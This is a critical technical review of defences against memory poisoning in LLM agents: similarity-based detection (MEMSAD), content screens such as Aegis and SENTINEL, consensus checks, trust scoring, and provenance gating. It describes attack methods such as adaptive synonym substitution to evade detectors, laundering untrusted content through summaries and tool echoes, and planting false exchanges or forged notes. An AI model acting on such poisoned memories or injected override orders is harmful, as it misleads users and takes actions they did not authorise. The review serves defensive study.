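With a threshold of 0.50, the detector rejects the first version and accepts the second, which matches the victim query better. The example meets the corollary's assumption. At the starting point, the gradients of the maximum and the mean are (0.8, 0) and (0.4, 0.48) in the two directions open to the entry, and their dot product is 0.32. The gradient of the combined score is (0.6, 0.24). A tiny step in the direction (1, −4) therefore raises s_max at a rate of 0.8 but lowers s_comb at a rate of 0.36 (0.6 − 0.96 = −0.36), so the failure doesn't depend on the size of the step.

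The attacker gains by making the entry less similar to queries that aren't targets. An attack on one narrow subject can do this without giving anything up, but an attack on everything the user asks can't, because the mean then covers its own targets. A defender could go back to s_max and recover the cap on similarity, but the paper adopted the combined score because it better detects attacks spread over many queries.

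### The calibration bound

A threshold computed from 50 entries differs from the one that the defender would get from unlimited data. Write τ_N for the estimated threshold and τ* = μ + κσ for the ideal one, where μ and σ are the true mean and standard deviation of benign scores. Theorem 11 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\tau_N-\tau^*|\le\sigma\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{2(N-1)}}\right)\sqrt{2\ln\frac4\delta}.$$

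For N = 50, κ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the factor multiplying σ is about 1.02. The paper gives the bound as 0.044, which implies a σ of about 0.043, and the measured error was 0.027. With 200 benign entries, the bound was 0.022 and the error 0.014, so quadrupling the sample roughly halved both.

The bound is plausible if benign scores are normally distributed, which part of the proof assumes. For the mean, however, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between −1 and 1 and does not contain σ. The proof inserts σ without justification. At N = 50, the inequality allows an error of 0.42 in the mean alone, while the theorem uses 0.018.

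The measured scores also don't look normally distributed. If they were, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and the detector would reject about 23 of every 1,000 benign entries at κ = 2. In the main validation, with 20 trials of 1,000 entries each, the false positive rate was zero, with an upper limit of 0.4%. Synthetic entries written to a few patterns could easily produce so few extreme scores, but a real user's notes might produce more.

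*MEMSAD* further claims that its calibration is close to optimal, because any threshold detector needs a number of benign samples on the order of 1/ρ². Here ρ is the distance between the average benign and poisoned scores, measured in standard deviations. For the three attacks the lower bound comes to between one and three samples, so it hardly constrains anyone. The same theorem contains a more informative quantity, the error that remains with a perfect threshold. If both kinds of score are normal and equally common, that error is

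$$\Phi(-\rho/2),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The paper's estimates of ρ are 1.93 for MINJA and 1.27 for InjecMEM, which give errors of 17% and 26%. More calibration data can't reduce these, because the benign and poisoned scores overlap.

### The certified radius

Lemma 8 promises certain detection of any entry that resembles the victim query much more than benign entries do. Let q* be the victim query, s_adv the poisoned entry's similarity to it, and s̄ the highest similarity to it among the benign reference entries, called the benign ceiling. If η is the calibration error allowed above, the claim is that the detector always rejects the entry when

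$$s_{\text{adv}}-\bar s>\kappa\hat\sigma+\eta.$$

The lemma requires q* to be in the history and not to be an outlier there. Its proof also assumes, without the lemma stating it, that the benign ceiling is at least τ* − η because the ceiling is a maximum over a sample. But that maximum is over similarities to one query, while the threshold comes from each benign entry's similarity to the whole history. If the store holds nothing on the victim's subject, the ceiling can be far below the threshold.

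For example, with μ̂ = 0.40, σ̂ = 0.04, κ = 2 and η = 0.04, the version of the detector that uses s_max has a threshold of 0.48, and the certificate requires a gap of more than 0.12. The victim has asked about a new subject, and the best benign entry has a similarity of 0.20 to that query. The attacker plants an entry with a similarity of 0.45 to the query, which is also its highest similarity to anything in the history. The gap is 0.25, about twice what the certificate requires, but the detector accepts the entry because 0.45 is below the threshold. The planted entry then ranks first for that query.

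With s_max, the certificate would be valid if the benign ceiling were at least μ̂ − η. The condition then simply guarantees that s_adv exceeds the threshold, which is the detector's own rule. For the deployed score even the proof's hidden assumption isn't enough. Following its algebra with equal weights on maximum and mean gives

$$s_{\text{adv}}-\bar s>\eta_{\text{mean}}+4\eta,$$

where η_mean allows for low similarity to the other queries. With the paper's values at N = 50, the last term alone is 0.18, whereas the stated condition asks for only 0.13.

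### Useful memories also resemble queries

A memory is useful because later queries retrieve it, so the entries a user needs most also have the highest similarity scores. In the invented example with the vegetarian user, the note about her diet had a cosine of 0.96 with the question about dinner, and an artificial entry with the same embedding as the question had 1.00. To separate the two, a detector would need a threshold within that narrow range.

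The number of benign entries the detector rejects depends heavily on the queries used to calibrate it. In one test, the defender set the threshold using four kinds of queries and then applied it to benign entries.

| Queries used for calibration | FPR, AgentPoison test | FPR, MINJA test |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as the real queries | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Half on the same subjects | 37.0% | 37.0% |
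| Random | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| From another field | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Memories resemble unrelated queries only slightly, so a threshold calibrated on such queries is far too low, and nearly every ordinary entry exceeds it. A new user, or one who takes up a new subject, could cause the same mismatch between calibration queries and actual ones.

The first row is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main test, which had no false positives at the same κ and store size, with queries on the right subjects. The difference might come from the text encoder. At κ = 2, five of six encoders had no false positives, while the sixth, BGE-Large, rejected 8.6% to 13.8% of benign entries. However, the calibration test's ranking scores match those of MiniLM, one of the five with no false positives.

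Those ranking scores are AUROC values, the probability that a random poisoned entry scores higher than a random benign one. With all four kinds of query, the value was 0.914 for MINJA and 0.816 for InjecMEM. *MEMSAD* concludes that the detector ranks entries equally well whatever the calibration queries. But the values are identical to three decimals, which suggests that only the threshold, not the scores, changed between the tests. If the history had consisted of random queries, each entry's score would have been different.

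Raising κ to 2.5 removed BGE-Large's false positives, but detection of InjecMEM fell from 80% to 60%. A separate test on 200 entries, presumably with MiniLM, showed the same trade-off.

| κ | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 80% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Which row is best depends on λ, the weight that the defender in the game puts on false positives.

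None of these tests used real conversations. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) used long dialogues from the LoCoMo dataset to measure the side effects of four other defences when no attack is present. It cites MEMSAD as an example of scoring by similarity but doesn't test it. Its results still show that a low false positive rate per memory can affect many questions. One defence, which asks a language model to judge each memory at retrieval, dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. Accuracy did not change measurably, which means many of the dropped memories weren't needed. A similarity detector's errors might do more harm, because it rejects the entries that most resemble what the user has been asking and never stores them.

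### Detection rates, alone and combined

*MEMSAD* compares its detector with three other defences and a combination, all of which act before the agent stores an entry.

The watermark marks legitimate entries with a statistical pattern. A secret list labels some of the possible characters green, and the defender's software favours these when it writes an entry. An entry of n characters, g of them green, gets the score

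$$z=\frac{g-\gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)n}},$$

where γ is the share of green characters expected by chance, here 0.45. The defence rejects entries with z below 1.5. For a text of 100 characters, chance would give 45 green ones, and an entry needs at least 53 to pass.

The validation defence uses fixed rules to check for suspicious wording. The probe defence, which the paper calls proactive, compares each entry with 16 prepared queries on eight subtopics and rejects it if the average similarity is above 0.19.

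| Defence | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Validation rules | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Probes | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| MEMSAD, ordinary calibration | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

These rates come from sets of 5 to 15 poisoned entries and vary within the paper. MEMSAD's detection rate for MINJA is 40% here, 80% in the comparison of encoders and 100% on the smaller store. The paper attributes the differences to different sets of poisoned entries and different calibration.

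The watermark's perfect result depends on the simulation's assumption that poisoned entries arrive without the mark. That assumption is reasonable for an attacker who writes directly to the database, but in MINJA and InjecMEM the agent itself writes the entry, so the defender's software would mark it as legitimate. The paper says the watermark "fails silently" in this case but still reports that it catches every MINJA entry.

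This matters for the composite, which the paper describes in three ways. The main text defines it as a weighted vote that gives the watermark 0.50, the rules 0.20 and the probes 0.30, and rejects an entry if the total exceeds 0.50. In an appendix, the paper retracts that formula and defines the composite as rejecting an entry if the watermark, MEMSAD or the probes flag it. In the test of spread between agents, the "composite" is MEMSAD alone with κ lowered to 1.

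Neither of the first two descriptions fits the table, according to an independent check. Under the weighted vote, the watermark's weight of 0.50 isn't enough to reject an entry on its own, so the rules or the probes must also flag it. For MINJA, those two together flag at most 40% + 7% = 47% of entries, so the composite couldn't reach the table's 100%. Under the appendix's rule, the composite rejects everything that any part rejects, so its false positive rate can't be below the probes' 1%, but the table gives zero.

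The appendix attributes the composite's perfect detection of MINJA to MEMSAD, because MINJA gets past the watermark. But in the same table, MEMSAD catches only 40% of MINJA's entries, and adding the probes raises that to at most 47%. Without the watermark, detection of InjecMEM would be at most 80%. The composite's success against attacks that work through conversation therefore depends on the watermark check, even though entries from such attacks would normally receive the watermark and so pass the check.

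The paper also compares its detector with general methods for finding unusual inputs. MEMSAD had a higher AUROC than the best of these, the Energy Score, on triggered AgentPoison (1.000 against 0.945) and InjecMEM (0.816 against 0.698), but a lower one on MINJA (0.914 against 0.969). GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the text of each entry, caught every poisoned entry with no false positives, but took about 1.2 seconds per entry. The planted texts were easy for a language model to spot because they contained openly suspicious phrases, such as an order to override all safety checks. Milder wording got past other filters that read the text, but it wouldn't necessarily help against a similarity score.

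### Spread between agents

When several agents share a store, one agent may retrieve a poisoned entry and save a new version of it for the others. *MEMSAD* models this spread as an epidemic in which agents are susceptible, infected or recovered. The model assumes that the detector catches all of MINJA's entries, and predicts that the infection then dies out.

The simulation gave a different result. It had 20 agents and a shared store of 200 benign entries and five MINJA-style poisoned entries. An agent that retrieved a poisoned entry had a 30% chance of saving it again. The figures are averages over five runs of 30 steps.

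| Defence | Agents exposed | Steps until 90% exposed | New poisoned entries | Entries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 | 23 | n/a |
| MEMSAD, κ = 2 | 100% | 14 | 18 | 5 |
| MEMSAD, κ = 1 | 0% | never | 0 | 2 |

At κ = 2, the detector let four of the five original entries through, and these reached every agent as quickly as without a defence, although there were 22% fewer new copies. The stricter setting, κ = 1, stopped the spread entirely, although it rejected only two of the original five. The other three must have stayed in the store without any agent retrieving them, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also doesn't give a false positive rate for this test, but on a store of the same size, κ = 1 rejected a tenth of benign entries.

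### Synonym substitution and MEMSAD+

The paper's strongest attacker knows the threshold and replaces words with synonyms from a list of more than 60 pairs. At each step, it picks the replacement that lowers the score most while keeping the entry among the k retrieved. After an average of four to five replacements per entry, 80% of MINJA's entries and all entries from the other two attacks evaded the detector, with almost no loss of retrieval.

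*MEMSAD* explains this as a loophole in gradient coupling, because replacing a word is a jump and not a small continuous change. Its Proposition 13 supposes that one replacement moves the embedding by at most ε, which is about 0.004 for the encoder used. After r replacements that turn c into c′,

$$|R(c')-R(c)|\le r\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad|s(c')-s(c)|\le r\varepsilon.$$

About five replacements can change retrieval similarity and the detector's score by at most about 0.02 each. The entries therefore remain retrievable, but the limit on the detector's score helps the defender. The replacements can bring an entry below the detection threshold only if it scored no more than about 0.02 above it.

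Much of the reported evasion may come from entries the detector would have missed anyway. In the main test, before any synonym substitution, it missed 60% of MINJA's entries, 80% of InjecMEM's and, with ordinary calibration, all of AgentPoison's. If the synonym test started from similar entries, substitution raised the miss rate by about 20 percentage points for MINJA and InjecMEM and not at all for AgentPoison. However, a figure in the paper shows the detector catching every original entry and the synonyms moving them below the threshold. The paper doesn't reconcile this with the main test.

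A separate table of detection rates after substitution adds to the confusion.

| Attack | Evaded in the adaptive test | MEMSAD: caught after substitution | MEMSAD+: caught after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MINJA | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| InjecMEM | 100% | 0% | 40% |

If 80% of MINJA's entries evade the detector, it can catch only 20% of them. For AgentPoison, both figures could be right, because the second table puts the trigger in the history and the first may not. The paper also says that MINJA's entries still satisfy the certified condition after substitution, with a gap of 0.13 against a requirement of 0.08, but a guarantee of detection can't hold for entries that evade the detector. The requirement at N = 50 is also about 0.13 according to the paper's calibration figures, so the condition is at best barely met.

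MEMSAD+ is meant to fix this weakness by checking spelling as well as meaning. It counts short sequences of characters in an entry and measures how far their frequencies differ from those in benign entries. It rejects the entry if either this distance or the original score is too high. Detection of InjecMEM rose from 20% to 60% for the original entries and from zero to 40% after substitution, while detection of MINJA stayed at 80% after substitution. The paper gives no false positive rate for MEMSAD+, but the rate can't be lower than the original detector's if the similarity threshold stays the same.

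An attacker could adapt to the spelling check too. By the formal result for MEMSAD+, r replacements lower the spelling distance by at most rδ, where δ is the largest change that one replacement can cause. The paper considers a δ much larger than ε an advantage because the check can then detect synonyms. But a larger δ also lets an attacker who picks common words reduce the distance further. The adaptive attacker in these tests chose synonyms to lower the similarity score, not the spelling distance.

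Neither check covers poison that is harmless one entry at a time. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,227 cases, also named MemPoison but unrelated to the attack of that name. Some of its attacks split a false claim over several entries. For example, one entry records that there are two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and a third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker. Other attacks use entries that stay inactive until a particular occasion, such as the monthly financial report. Baseline defences that screen entries before storage, such as consistency checks, greatly reduced attacks by a single openly false entry but did not reliably stop these two kinds. Gao and colleagues didn't test MEMSAD. Its mean term was designed for an entry that resembles many queries, not for several entries that do harm only together.

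## Defences that judge what a memory says

Some defences examine the claim in a memory entry, before the agent stores the entry or after the agent retrieves it. MEMSAD's similarity score does not reflect what is claimed.

### Screening before storage

A content screen applies fixed rules, a second model or both to each candidate entry. Aegis, an open-source memory system, does this in four stages. The first checks length and format, the second looks for passwords, card numbers and other secrets, and the third matches patterns typical of prompt injection, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. The fourth uses a language model to classify entries that come from untrusted sources, go into a shared store or were flagged as suspicious in the third stage. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) compared this pipeline with other filters.

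| Filter | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Benign text with suspicious words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 (small classifier) | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all stages with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the pipeline catches 83.2% of indirect injections and flags only 1.5% of the benign text, but no single version achieves both. Haiku alone caught more attacks than the full pipeline. The advantage of the first three stages is speed. They take tens of microseconds per entry, compared with about 200 milliseconds for the small classifiers.

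The secrets detector caught every indirect injection that those three stages detected, because the payloads contained strings that looked like credentials. The injection rules caught none, so an attacker who left out such strings would probably get past all three stages.

Karamchandani and colleagues built a more specialised screen, SENTINEL, against FARMA, their own attack with forged notes about completed checks. Its main component, the Reasoning Guard, scores five signals from 0 to 1:

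- the note's declared source wouldn't normally write such a note;
- the note cites more past runs than the store contains;
- it is dense with stock phrases such as "established pattern";
- it claims a perfect record over many runs;
- it opens with a formula typical of forged notes.

The guard averages the five scores and rejects the note if the result is above 0.5. Two signals can raise the average to at most 0.4, so the guard needs at least three to reject a note. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate from 100% to zero on the health-record agent, from 52% to 6% on question answering and from 48% to zero on shopping. On the health-record agent, removing the Reasoning Guard brought the rate back to 100%, while removing any other single layer did not change it.

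However, the guard's list of stock phrases comes from an analysis of FARMA's templates, so the test partly measures whether the guard recognises the text it was built from. In a preliminary test, an attacker who knew the guard's patterns paraphrased the forged notes, and the guard gave no significant protection.

### Why a plain false statement gets through

A content screen can only catch a memory that contains something recognisable, such as a command, a password or a stock phrase. Karunanidhi tested an attack that has none of these, using LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in about 50 sessions of chat. For each of 120 questions, a language model used the question and its correct answer to write three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer. In one exchange, the assistant tells a user who has 20 Spotify playlists that they have 15. The model wrote each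 set of exchanges in a single pass, without tuning it against the retrieval system.

Aegis rejected none of the 360 planted exchanges. They made up 1.2% of the corpus but reduced accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. The system retrieved 15 memories per question, and planted exchanges filled 20% of those places, so all three planted for a question normally reached the prompt. One of them ranked first for every question.

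The attack was more targeted than the figure of 1.2% suggests. Each question had its own store of about 250 exchanges, and all three planted ones addressed exactly that question. The attack would do much less harm to a user who asked about subjects the attacker hadn't prepared for.

Karunanidhi argues that a better content screen wouldn't help, because to recognise that 15 is wrong it would need the right number, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory. This is true of a screen that checks only the new entry. A system that also checks the store can detect that two entries disagree, as the most effective defence against PipePoison did. But a disagreement shows only that at least one entry is wrong or out of date, not which one. An entry can go out of date for ordinary reasons, such as a user deleting a playlist.

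### Comparing what several memories suggest

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, propose a check that runs after retrieval and uses the other retrieved memories as the standard of comparison:

1. The agent retrieves several memories, four in the main tests.
2. For each memory separately, a language model works out an answer to the query and writes the reasoning as a chain of entities and relationships.
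3. A model acting as judge summarises what most of the chains have in common, then decides whether each chain is consistent with that summary.
4. The system drops the memories behind the inconsistent chains.

The system also saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" in a separate store. If a later plan resembles a lesson, the agent has to revise the plan before acting.

In one example, the query asks what is essential to societal security. Two memories lead to the answer "identity", while a poisoned one contains an instruction to change the letter of the answer. The judge rejects the poisoned memory because its reasoning chain has nothing to do with the question. The check can also discard benign memories, as it does here with one about sovereignty.

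The main test used AgentPoison against a health-record agent, with two language models and two retrieval models, DPR and REALM. Each cell shows the figure without the defence, then with it.

| Set-up | Poison retrieved | End-to-end attack success | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 83.0% → 71.3% |
| Llama, DPR | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 36.2% | 62.5% → 63.8% |
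| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 2.1% | 100% → 12.8% | 76.6% → 75.1% |
| Llama, REALM | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% |

The abstract's claim of a reduction of over 95% matches the retrieval column but not the end-to-end column. The percentages fit a test of 47 queries, where 2.1% is one query and 36.2% is 17. In the first two rows, the agent apparently received poison for one query but failed on 17. Ordinary mistakes probably explain most of these failures, since the agent also makes many mistakes with a clean memory. If so, the end-to-end column understates how well the defence works.

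The defence lowered MINJA's average success rate on multiple-choice questions from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Protection varied with the word the attack targeted. The rate fell from 70% to 10% for "water" but only from 80% to 70% for "patient".

Retrieving more memories made the check stronger. On the health-record agent with Llama and DPR, attack success fell from 42.1% with two retrieved memories (k = 2) to about 4% with eight. Sunil and colleagues found the opposite on an agent without this defence, where a larger k let more poisoned records into the prompt. With a consensus check, the additional benign memories outnumber the poisoned ones if the attacker has planted only a few.

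FARMA's repeated notes break that condition. Karamchandani and colleagues tested the attack against two versions of A-MemGuard, one rule-based and one with a language model as judge, and it still succeeded in every trial on the health-record agent. The rule-based version helped slightly on the other two agents, reducing success to 46% on question answering and 38% on shopping. However, the store apparently contained no genuine notes, so no benign majority could form. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, argue that coordinated attacks leave signs in the entries' metadata, which content-based defences do not check.

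A-MemGuard can compare reasoning even when the store holds only bare facts, because it generates the reasoning itself from each memory and the query. From the false entry about playlists it could build the chain "user → has → 15 playlists", and from the true entry the same chain with 20 in place of 15. Neither chain looks odd, so the judge can only choose the number that more entries support, and an attacker who plants three copies of the false entry may succeed.

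Wei and colleagues came closest to this case in a test where cooperating agents received misinformation. A-MemGuard reduced an error score from 3.20 to 2.15, but a language model that only audited the memories achieved 2.20, so the consensus check added little in that test.

### Trust scores that fade with age

Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate entry in their health-record agent a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model assesses whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. Further checks adjust the score, for instance if the entry redirects one patient's number to another. The system stores only entries with high enough scores. At retrieval, it lowers each score according to the entry's age and ignores entries below a threshold.

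The paper describes the decay in words and gives no formula. One common form that fits the description is

$$t_{\text{eff}}=t_0\,e^{-\lambda a},$$

where t₀ is the score at storage, a is the entry's age and λ sets the speed of decay. If trust halves every 90 days and the threshold is 0.5, an entry stored with full trust drops out after 90 days. A true note about an allergy fades as fast as a false one, and an attacker can always plant a fresh entry.

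The researchers sent the same 101 poison queries to agents running on two different models.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate entries | 23 | 151 |
| Accepted | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned entries among those accepted | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of rejected entries | 0 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Scores of accepted entries | n/a | all 1.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory contained no poisoned entries because the system stored nothing. Only two of the 23 rejected entries came from poison queries, so most of the others were presumably legitimate. With Gemini, about two thirds of the stored entries were poisoned.

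No threshold could have separated the poisoned entries from the benign ones in the Gemini run, because all 54 poisoned and 28 benign entries scored exactly 1.0. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs careful calibration, but the problem in this run was the score, which the guard model's misplaced confidence pushed to its maximum. Decay had no effect in either run, because the first left no entries to decay and a simulated retrieval in the second kept all 82.

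The score also depended on comparing the agent's answers with the correct answers in the dataset, which a working system wouldn't have. Even with this information, the defence failed on Gemini.

### Adding trust to the similarity score

Since its content screen stored every false statement, Aegis has to rely on ranking to keep them out of the prompt. It assigns trust according to the channel through which an entry arrived. Text from web pages and tools gets a trust value τ of 0, and the user's own conversation gets 0.7. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score that decides an entry's rank is

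$$\text{score}(m)=w_s\cos(E(q),E(m))+w_t\,\tau(m),$$

where $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the weights on similarity and trust. An untrusted entry outranks one from the user's conversation only if its similarity is higher by more than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

Aegis originally used $w_s$ = 0.60 and $w_t$ = 0.15, giving a margin of 0.175. The planted exchanges in Karunanidhi's test echoed the wording of the questions, so their similarity was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence, which easily exceeded the margin. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raises the margin to 0.544.

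| Set-up | Accuracy | Share of retrieved memories that were poisoned | Poison ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean store | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, no trust term | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, original weights | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, new weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The original weights made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The new weights recovered part of the lost accuracy. However, every untrusted entry in this test was poison, so the defence could hide them all without hiding any legitimate ones.

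Karunanidhi therefore built two more corpora. In the first, benign text that contained no answers made up about 94% of the untrusted entries. The new weights still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700, partly by hiding irrelevant text that might otherwise have distracted the model. The second corpus contained no poison, but the evidence for every answer came from an untrusted channel. Adding the trust term lowered accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042, and the system then retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions.

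For example, suppose a web page contains the answer and has a similarity of 0.80 to the question. With the new weights, it scores 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. An irrelevant remark by the user with a similarity of 0.30 scores 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.38, so it ranks higher. Fifteen such remarks are enough to push the page out of the prompt.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight on trust is usable, because one large enough to stop an attacker also shuts out legitimate untrusted content. The tests covered only two weights, and an intermediate one might work when the similarities are more spread out. But when poison and genuine evidence on the same question both come from untrusted channels, they get the same trust value, so similarity alone decides which ranks higher. If the poison matches the question better, any weight that excludes it also excludes the evidence.

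The paper suggests replacing the trust term with a quota that reserves a limited number of retrieved places for untrusted entries, but doesn't test this. A quota would limit how many poisoned entries are retrieved and keep untrusted evidence available when there is no attack. During an attack, however, the same ordering problem returns, because if the quota were three, three well-matched planted entries would fill it.

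### What attack success rates hide

The five defences differ in what they cost, and their evaluations often leave those costs out.

| Defence | Tested on an attacker who knew it? | Accuracy without an attack | Time or computation | Benign entries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis content screen | No | No answers lost in the benchmark | Tens of microseconds for stages 1–3; stage 4 adds a model call | 109 of 124,462 chat exchanges |
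| SENTINEL | Yes, little protection | Not reported | Under 1 millisecond per write | 0 of 326 |
| A-MemGuard | Only by FARMA, designed to defeat consensus | From 11.7 points lower to 14.1 higher | Tokens rose from about 3,600 to 7,800 | Not reported |
| Trust score with decay | No | Not reported | Not reported | All candidates with GPT-4o-mini |
| Trust term in ranking | No | As low as 0.042 | Not reported | None rejected, but all untrusted evidence hidden |

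An attack success rate would not show the damage in the last two rows. No poisoning attack succeeded against the health-record agent whose memory was empty. In the corpus without poison, no attack could succeed with or without the trust term, but the term made the memory almost useless. Karunanidhi therefore recommends reporting the share of the original accuracy that remains. In the main test, this was 35% without the trust term and 56% with the new weights.

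This measure also includes harm from attacks that don't produce the answer the attacker wanted. If planted entries crowd out the evidence and the agent says it doesn't know, the attack has failed by the usual definition, but the user has still lost the memory's benefit. In the corpus with untrusted evidence, 96.2% of the answers under the new weights were refusals of this kind. These refusals are safer than confident false answers, but an attacker who wanted only to disable the memory would have succeeded.

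The defender's loss in *MEMSAD*'s game is less one-sided than an attack success rate, because it includes the false positive rate. But that rate counts only benign entries that the detector rejects, and a ranking rule rejects nothing. In the corpus with untrusted evidence, both terms of the loss would be zero, so the new weights would count as a perfect defence.

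## Defences that track where a memory came from, and repair after an attack

A content screen can't recognise a plausible false statement, so a defence can instead record where each entry came from and limit what that entry can cause the agent to do. Aegis gave entries a ranking bonus based on their origin, which could completely hide legitimate untrusted entries. The two systems below let an agent keep and retrieve untrusted entries, but the agent can't use them to decide on a payment, an email or another consequential action without further approval.

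### How an untrusted origin gets lost

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which attackers can "launder" an entry, so that its untrusted origin disappears but its effect remains:

- **The agent's own summary.** The agent rewrites a web page in its own words, and the note then looks like the agent's own knowledge.
- **An echo by a trusted tool.** The agent passes the attacker's text to a tool that the defender trusts, and the tool returns it as trusted output.
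- **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places, and the agent takes the repetition for agreement.

Some earlier defences record lineage by linking each entry to the entries it derives from. A paraphrase can break such a link, so the system needs a default for whether to trust entries with unclear lineage. Louck tested both defaults on three models. When these entries were treated as trusted, attacks succeeded in 78% of cases through summaries and 74% through tool echoes. When they were treated as untrusted, the summary attacks stopped, but tool echoes still succeeded in 74% of cases, and the system blocked every legitimate action whose lineage was unclear.

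### Authority that depends on origin

Louck's own system, TMA-NM, uses a monitor outside the language model to label each memory entry when the agent writes it. The label depends only on the channel through which the content arrived, not on the content itself. The agent may act on entries from the user or a trusted tool and may use its own notes to inform answers, but it may not act on entries from outside sources.

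With labels ordered from untrusted through agent to trusted, a new entry gets the lowest label among its channel and its sources:

$$\ell(\text{new})=\min\{\ell(\text{channel}),\ell(s_1),\ldots,\ell(s_n)\}.$$

A summary of an untrusted page is therefore untrusted, however harmless it looks. The monitor can't inspect what happens inside most tools, so it also treats a tool's output as untrusted if any input was. No one can reliably tell which passages a model drew on when it wrote a note, so the cautious choice is to count everything in the context window as a source. One untrusted web page would then make every later note in that session untrusted.

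When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor looks at the value that matters most, such as the account to be paid. If an untrusted entry supplied it, the action needs one of two things:

- confirmation of the value by at least two independent trusted sources;
- the user's approval of this particular action, which covers one tool, value and amount and expires after one use.

Sources count as independent only if different organisations or departments run them and they don't draw on the same data. Untrusted entries never count as corroboration, so an attacker can't corroborate a false memory by planting many of them.

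### What the first proof covers

Louck described the system in TLA+, a formal language for specifying how a system can change, and used a program to check every state the system could reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and required two confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted entry caused an action without the required approval. The program found violations when the gate relied on content or lineage, and when the monitor didn't fix the labels when entries were written.

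The program also verified that no single step can take the small model from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions, but leaves a fully machine-checked proof of the general case to future work.

The model allows an action only if it meets the security property to be proved, so no action can violate that property. The proof mainly shows that no other step, such as rewriting an entry, can get around this condition.

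The proof assumes that the monitor labels every origin correctly. An attacker who takes control of a trusted tool can produce false entries with trusted labels. Requiring two sources limits the damage when the value itself came from an untrusted entry. In a test on three models, no attacks succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations stopped those attacks too.

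The monitor must also identify which memory supplied the value. One of Louck's studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. Matching could also fail if the agent assembles an account number from several fragments.

### What the benchmark adds

The main benchmark used eight models. All five set-ups in the table carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

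| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Unconfirmed legitimate actions carried out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Access control that assumes clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results of these comparisons follow partly from the rules that Louck wrote for each defence. A system that treats all stored memories as clean must do as badly as having no defence once the memory is poisoned. TMA-NM's zeros likewise follow from its rule, because the benchmark supplies correct labels.

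A test with Mem0 is more informative, because Mem0 rewrites entries, which could have removed their labels. The attack succeeded in half of the 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, which keeps its labels outside the store. TMA-NM also allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same as the undefended agent. The test covered only two attack scenarios.

TMA-NM doesn't prevent false answers. An agent may still repeat an untrusted claim to the user, though it should show the source.

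### PerMIT: keeping the text from the model that acts

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted memories from the model that plans and acts. A second model, which has no tools, reads these memories and searches them on request. The planning model receives only a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content.

When the planning model in PerMIT passes a handle to a tool, a confirmation gate shows the exact content the handle refers to, its source and the user's instruction. The user or a verifying model accepts or rejects the content. If they accept it, PerMIT creates a trusted copy that the agent may use again with the same tool. PerMIT treats all tool output as untrusted, so an attacker can't make content trusted by getting a trusted tool to repeat it.

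Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. Action integrity means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or accepted for that tool. Reasoning integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted memories:

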